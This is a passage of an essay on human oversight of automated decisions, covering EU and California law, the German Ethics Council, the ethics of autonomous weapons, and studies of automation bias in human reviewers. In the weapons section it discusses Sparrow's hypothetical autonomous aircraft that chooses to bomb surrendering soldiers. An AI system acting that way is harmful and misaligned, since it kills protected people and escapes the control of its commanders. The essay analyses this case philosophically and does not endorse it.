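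Another part of the package could weaken the ban indirectly. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes. In one, six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court upheld their claims to specified data and explanations. Under the proposals, a company could resist such a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute works for trade unions, and the study predicts how courts would apply rules that don't yet exist, but its concern is reasonable because a driver can't use a ban on fully automated decisions without finding out that the decision about her was fully automated.

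### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works differently. It lets a high-risk system produce the decision, but requires developers to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. "High-risk" covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits. (For courts, the preamble goes further and reserves the final decision for people.)

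The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second person could catch mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a system scans 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches one in a thousand, producing 100 false matches. If one checker wrongly confirms a tenth of those, ten innocent people remain under suspicion. A second checker with the same error rate would reduce that to one, provided the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

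The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which doesn't require any view about whether software understands what it is doing. A wiser credit system would probably create less risk, but it would still be high-risk under the act, which mostly classifies systems by their use. Even a system with good judgment could receive false data or be hacked, and somebody would then need to be able to stop it.

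These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

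### Firing by software in California

From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. The ban is part of SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Before the signing, state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first law of its kind in the United States (California Senate, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

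If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the data about her if she asks. In a lawsuit over the human check, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

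Lawmakers were mostly concerned about mistakes. In *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that these systems may learn from biased data, draw inferences that nobody can follow, and fail to account for the complexity of human behaviour. The committee describes a company whose cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, causing some to lose bonuses. Another example is a journalist who got consistently high scores from a hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

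Those cameras lacked something like wisdom on the functional reading, because they could not distinguish a careless driver from an unlucky one. A system that could do so would resolve this complaint, but McNerney's other reason, quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), would still apply: "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." An employer could lose control to a wise system as easily as to a foolish one, perhaps more easily, since managers would have fewer occasions to overrule it.

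The law is a compromise. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because he thought it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). The vetoed bill covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and it protected contractors as well as employees, according to *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026). The new law leaves all of that out. It protects someone who is losing a job but not someone whom software refuses to hire. This difference is better explained by a decision about where the harm is worst and how much regulation employers would accept than by a principle that no machine may judge a worker.

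The lawmakers also weakened the review. In June 2026, the bill required the human reviewer to investigate independently. The final version lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. A manager who reads in the van's log that the driver braked hard eleven times could confirm the braking and perhaps conclude that the output was sound. She would have to watch the video to see the cars that cut him off. The law requires her to reject misleading output, but she may not realize that it is misleading unless she is curious enough to watch the video.

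California adopted a related rule for medicine on the same day. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. No matter how well a program diagnosed patients, it would not have a licence unless the legislature created one for programs.

### The German Ethics Council's argument from reason

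None of these laws says that machines can't really decide. The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament, came much closer to saying so in its March 2023 report, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines").

The council starts from the idea that a person acts when she does something intentionally and for reasons, which she can explain and others can criticise. This takes practical reason, and the council thinks human reason depends on having a body, feelings and a life among other people. In its view, software may simulate some of this but has none of it, so it doesn't act in the full sense and can't be responsible for anything. The council concludes that AI must not replace people and that responsibility must stay with them.

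This is the argument from missing capacities on the inner reading, with responsibility as the linking premise. As in the disability claim, that premise supports a rule about accountability more directly than it supports a ban on delegation.

Another of the council's arguments is easier to defend. The council asks whether handing over a task expands or reduces people's authorship of their own actions, and it applies this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The answer can differ from person to person. Software that helps a social worker judge whether a child is in danger may let her notice patterns she would have missed, which expands what she can do. But if she starts to treat its score as final, the child's parents lose the chance to persuade her. Because this argument is about the effects on people, it would still apply if the software had reasons and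 intentions of its own.

### Who answers for a killing?

The argument from missing capacities is most influential in the debate about autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these as weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without human intervention. Some ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles this way. Most of the dispute is about weapons that would attack people.

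In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. If a human pilot did this, a court could try her for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court could fairly try when the aircraft does it.

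Sparrow considers the programmers first. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will do things they couldn't predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out, but the more it chooses for itself, the less his orders determine who dies. As for the machine, Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in the right way. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who can kill but can't be held fully responsible for it, and whose officers can't fully control them.

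Only the step about punishing the machine depends on its inability to suffer. A machine that could suffer might close the gap, but it would also have a claim not to be sent to war. That would be a problem because armies want these weapons partly so that nobody on their own side has to die.

Critics can instead dispute the step about the commander. An officer who fires artillery near a village knows that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for taking that risk. He is likewise responsible for using an autonomous weapon if tests show how often it attacks the wrong people. If nobody can say how often it will do so, using it is reckless, and he is responsible for that too.

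This reply doesn't cover a weapon that passes honest and thorough tests but then kills surrendering soldiers in circumstances that no reasonable person would have foreseen. But human soldiers also kill people through blameless mistakes, and few people conclude that armies may not use soldiers. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for each death. If a raid by soldiers would probably kill four of them and ten civilians, a weapon that would kill nine civilians and no soldiers leaves neither group worse off. A weapon that would kill thirteen civilians and no soldiers saves a life overall, but only by shifting danger from soldiers to civilians.

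### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules for a machine to follow. Like DeVita's similar argument, this is less convincing for language models, which learn from examples. The second is that even a weapon that always attacked the right targets wouldn't do so for the right reasons.

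Purves and colleagues argue that a soldier's reasons for killing matter even in a just war. Their example is a soldier who hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. When his country goes to war against them for a just cause, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him if a better-motivated soldier were available. A machine doesn't hate anyone, but Purves and colleagues compare it to a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills. On the main philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires either a belief and a desire or the ability to see something as a reason. They think machines meet neither condition.

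The obvious reply is that soldiers' motives vary too. Some fight to defend their country, and others because they were conscripted, their friends are in danger or they need the pay. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. If killing were permissible only for the right reasons, few armies could fight. The laws of war mostly regulate conduct, such as whom a soldier attacks and how much harm he does to civilians, and don't require him to fire out of a sense of justice.

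Purves and colleagues can accept much of this, because they claim only that motives count for something, not that bad motives make every killing wrong. On their view, an army should prefer people who act for the right reasons, other things being equal. If a machine would save many more civilians, that advantage could outweigh the objection, so their argument matters most in practice when machines and soldiers perform about equally well. An army usually can't tell which of its soldiers have good motives, but if Purves and colleagues are right, it knows that its machines have none.

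A more practical version of the objection is that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a legitimate target, and a weapon that followed the law perfectly would have shot him, but Orwell no longer saw him as a "Fascist", only as a fellow creature. Yet fear, grief and revenge have also led soldiers to commit massacres, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than people in war partly because they lack such emotions. Evidence on how often soldiers show mercy and how often they commit atrocities could favour either side.

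As with the loan system, changing the facts can show whether a weapon acts for the right reason in the functional sense. For example, a tester could remove the ammunition from a truck and see whether the weapon spares it. Purves and colleagues require more than passing this test, because the soldier without feelings would pass it too.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal talks began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, policymakers should not anthropomorphise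 the technology.

The group later received a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument that might or might not be a treaty. Its drafts have proposed banning weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and limiting the rest, including by requiring human judgement and control suited to the context. The mandate called for a report to the convention's seventh review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new treaty there.

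Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough for a resolution. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further consultations on autonomous weapons, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against and 15 states abstained. But the General Assembly can't force any state to accept a treaty, and a ban wouldn't bind the main military powers unless they joined it.

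Not all arguments for limits depend on what machines lack. The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Better machines might be more predictable, which could weaken the case for the first ban. The case for the second rests on ethical concerns about leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software, which is closer to the inner reading. Others fear that cheap autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, because a government could attack without risking its own soldiers. Giving the weapons wisdom might make this worse if voters then trusted them to carry out the attack well. A weapon wise enough to refuse an unjust order would be an exception, but few militaries would buy one.

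### How many of the rules would survive?

Even if machines gained all four capacities on the functional reading, and somehow on the inner reading too, the three laws would still apply, because none of them makes an exception for a machine with a mind. Article 22 covers any decision made solely by automated processing, however wise the machine. Whether the reasons for the laws would still hold is a separate question.

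| Rule | Main reason | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protecting people from errors and discrimination, and letting them contest decisions | The need for someone to answer objections |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reducing risks to health, safety and rights | The need to stop a faulty or hacked system |
| California's SB 947 | Preventing unfair dismissals and keeping people in control | The wish for human control |
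| German Ethics Council's limits | Machines lack reason and can't be responsible | The concern for people's own ability to act |
| UN principle on responsibility for weapons | Machines can't be accountable | The duty of states to answer for the weapons they use |

By this count, three of the five rules would keep a substantial part of their original justification, and all three are binding laws. The other two would lose the main reason their makers gave, though people could still defend them using the considerations in the last column.

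The functional capacities would do most to weaken the three laws, because human review would seem an expensive delay if a system rarely made mistakes. Employers and banks would then press for wider exceptions. In the EU, they might get these without any change to the ban, because Article 22 already lets a national parliament authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

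## Does a human reviewer supply what the machine lacks?

Many rules let a machine recommend a decision as long as a person checks it. The assumption is that this person will supply the curiosity and judgment the machine lacks and be able to answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, but adds that it works only under certain conditions.

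Suppose the disability agency now has an official review every recommendation its system makes. He receives the former bus driver's file marked "refuse", along with the doctor's note that she walked without help. He can wonder whether the doctor saw her on a good day, but that ability protects her only if he uses it and then finds out.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, students used an automated aid in a simple flight simulation. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when their instruments contradicted the aid.

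Trained professionals can make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in hospitals, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection.

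Training reviewers to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given only correct advice.

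The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of that gap may be due to doctors lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Even a doctor who ignored every planted error would have had less help than a doctor in the other group.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more careful. All 72 participants could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so the doctors may have been deferring to those models instead of ChatGPT.

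Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors with the chatbot weren't copying its output, though they might have made little use of it.

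### A court that rejected nothing

Human reviewers approve things too readily even when no AI is involved. When someone in Los Angeles doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court staff have four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. One such defect is a debt too old to sue over.

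Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement and cites the passages it relies on. They tested it with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

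In 11 reviews of cases that deserved outright rejection, students working alone rejected eight, and students with the assistant rejected nine. That difference is too small to credit to the assistant, but even the students working alone did far better than the court. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court, which probably explains much of their better performance. They were also more inclined to reject cases in general, and without the assistant they wrongly rejected 18 percent of the cases that had no defect warranting outright rejection.

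### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and they help vendors and agencies avoid accountability.

The driver's agency could defend a system that misjudges fluctuating illnesses by saying that an official checks every refusal. If the driver proves that the refusal was wrong, the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that the official approved the decision. On paper there is no responsibility gap, because the official signed the letter. But he did not choose the system, set his workload or know about the flaw, so he is taking the blame for other people's decisions.

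Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to take most of the responsibility for oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The Los Angeles study is the sort of evidence an agency could offer. It also suggests that people can oversee a system reasonably well under good conditions, so Green's first point applies more to how agencies usually organise oversight than to oversight itself.

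### Can an agency organise the review better?

One reply to Green is that reviewers need more time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure made little difference to how often pathologists gave up a correct judgment for incorrect AI advice. They made their own estimates from tissue samples before seeing the AI system's, and they made this mistake in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

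Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. If the official has to write a page to overturn a recommendation but can accept it with a click, he will be tempted to accept it. But reviewers who often disagree don't necessarily make better decisions. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations, but in a study of 62 judges only some did better than the algorithm. Those judges seem to have been better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. Other research suggests that racial bias contributes to some overrides. Authority is therefore most useful to an official who can get information the system doesn't have, for example by phoning the driver.

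Another proposal is that reviewers should reach their own view before they see the machine's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors record an answer to each dermatology question before seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The doctors then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

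In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. Trusting the sources was reasonable, because the system was usually right when they supported it. But a reviewer who has already found the right answer can still give it up when a source seems to support the system's wrong one.

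Having the official judge first may not be essential either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved both when AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. For the agency, the main advantage of having the official judge first would be a record of what he thought before he saw the recommendation. The main drawback is that he would have to work through every file without the system's help, which removes much of the reason for buying it.

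The agency could instead send him only the hard cases. If he can work for 400 minutes a day and receives 20 files instead of 200, he has 20 minutes for each. The difficulty is knowing which files are hard. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and not only on how competent they are. (It did not test any reviewers.)

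Suppose the system gets 20 of the 200 files wrong and sends the official the 20 files it is least confident about. If these include 12 of the errors and he corrects them all, eight errors remain among the 180 files he never sees. The driver's file could easily be one of those eight, since a clear note from a doctor might make the system very confident. The agency should therefore also send him some randomly chosen files, and stop claiming that a person reviews every decision.

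### Whose reasons does the decision rest on?

Even an official who studies the driver's file may rely on a belief that came from the system to reach his conclusion. The philosopher Dina Babushkina examines such decisions in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, where she describes AI as a kind of "plug" that takes over part of a person's deliberation.

In her example, you will adopt an animal if it is a dog but not if it is a wolf. You can't see the animal and have only an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate. Unknown to you, all the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, so it identifies wolves by the snow in the background. If this animal is a wolf photographed on grass, the system may classify it as a dog, and you may adopt it.

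Your reason for adopting the animal is that it is a dog. That reason is your own, but your only ground for believing it is the system's output. Babushkina argues that you must therefore evaluate the output as a reason, by asking what its apparent authority is based on. If the output doesn't give you good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, you don't have enough information to decide. You should then look for other confirmation or accept that you are taking a risk with other people's safety.

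She contrasts this with thinking of responsibility only as blame. Someone ready to take the blame if the animal bites may have done nothing to find out whether it is a wolf. An oversight rule that requires only an official's signature has the same weakness, because it settles who will answer for a mistake but gives that person no way to prevent it.

In the driver's case, the official accepts the legal rule that people who can work don't qualify, but he believes the driver can work because of the system's output. If he has never considered whether that output is a good reason to believe this, the refusal rests partly on his reasons and partly on a pattern in old files that perhaps nobody has examined. He may sincerely say "I refused her because she can work", but he can't give any reason for thinking so except the system's output.

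Babushkina holds that correct beliefs based on such a system are largely a matter of luck, and that people should never use AI in decisions without some further check on the truth. But doctors rely on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, and they are right to, because the tests have a good record on patients like theirs. A good record could justify the official's trust in the same way, if it includes people whose illness comes and goes. The dog-or-wolf system fails because its success rate covers only one kind of photograph. So the official doesn't need to understand how the system works, but he needs to know what the agency has tested it on. His decision then rests partly on the testers' reasons, much as it already rests on the doctor's.

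### Two minutes for each file

Suppose the official has two minutes for each of 200 files a day, or six hours and 40 minutes of work, and overturns 1 percent of the recommendations. The results could be very different with the same two changes a day, so the rate alone doesn't establish that he is a rubber stamp, as a critic might say, or that the system is reliable, as the agency might say.

| Situation | Errors by the system | Errors he corrects | Correct results he overturns | Errors that remain |
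|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful official | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse system, official misses most errors | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Worse system, official overturns the wrong files | 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

The two minutes spent on each file are stronger evidence than the 1 percent. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed about 14 minutes to check a debt case properly. If a disability file takes ten minutes, the official can read 40 a day and has no time for the other 160. A ten-minute call to the driver would take the time now spent on five files.

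To interpret the 1 percent, the agency has to know how many errors he catches. It could slip 50 old files with known errors into his work over a month. If he overturns five of them, he catches about 10 percent. Assuming that his two daily changes are correct and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the number of real errors is about:

$$\frac{2}{0.10} = 20 \text{ a day}$$

He therefore misses about 18. If he had overturned 45 of the 50 planted files, the same calculation would give about 2.2 errors a day, and his low rate would be a sign that the system is good.

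This doesn't settle whether he decides the cases. Formally he decides all 200, because he can change any result. But the outcomes may not depend on his judgment. He could agree with the system 99 percent of the time because he reached the same conclusions or because he never tried to reach any. An average also can't show how he handled a particular file. He may have noticed the date on the driver's medical note and spent ten minutes on it.

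The agency could find out more by giving two groups of officials the same old files as an exercise, with the recommendation "refuse" on every file for one group and "pay" on every file for the other. If the first group refuses 95 percent of the applicants and the second refuses 10 percent, the officials are mostly following the recommendation. If the figures are 60 and 55 percent, they are mostly going by the files. Following the recommendation may be sensible if the system has proved more accurate than the officials, but the agency can't count their approval as an independent check when they do.
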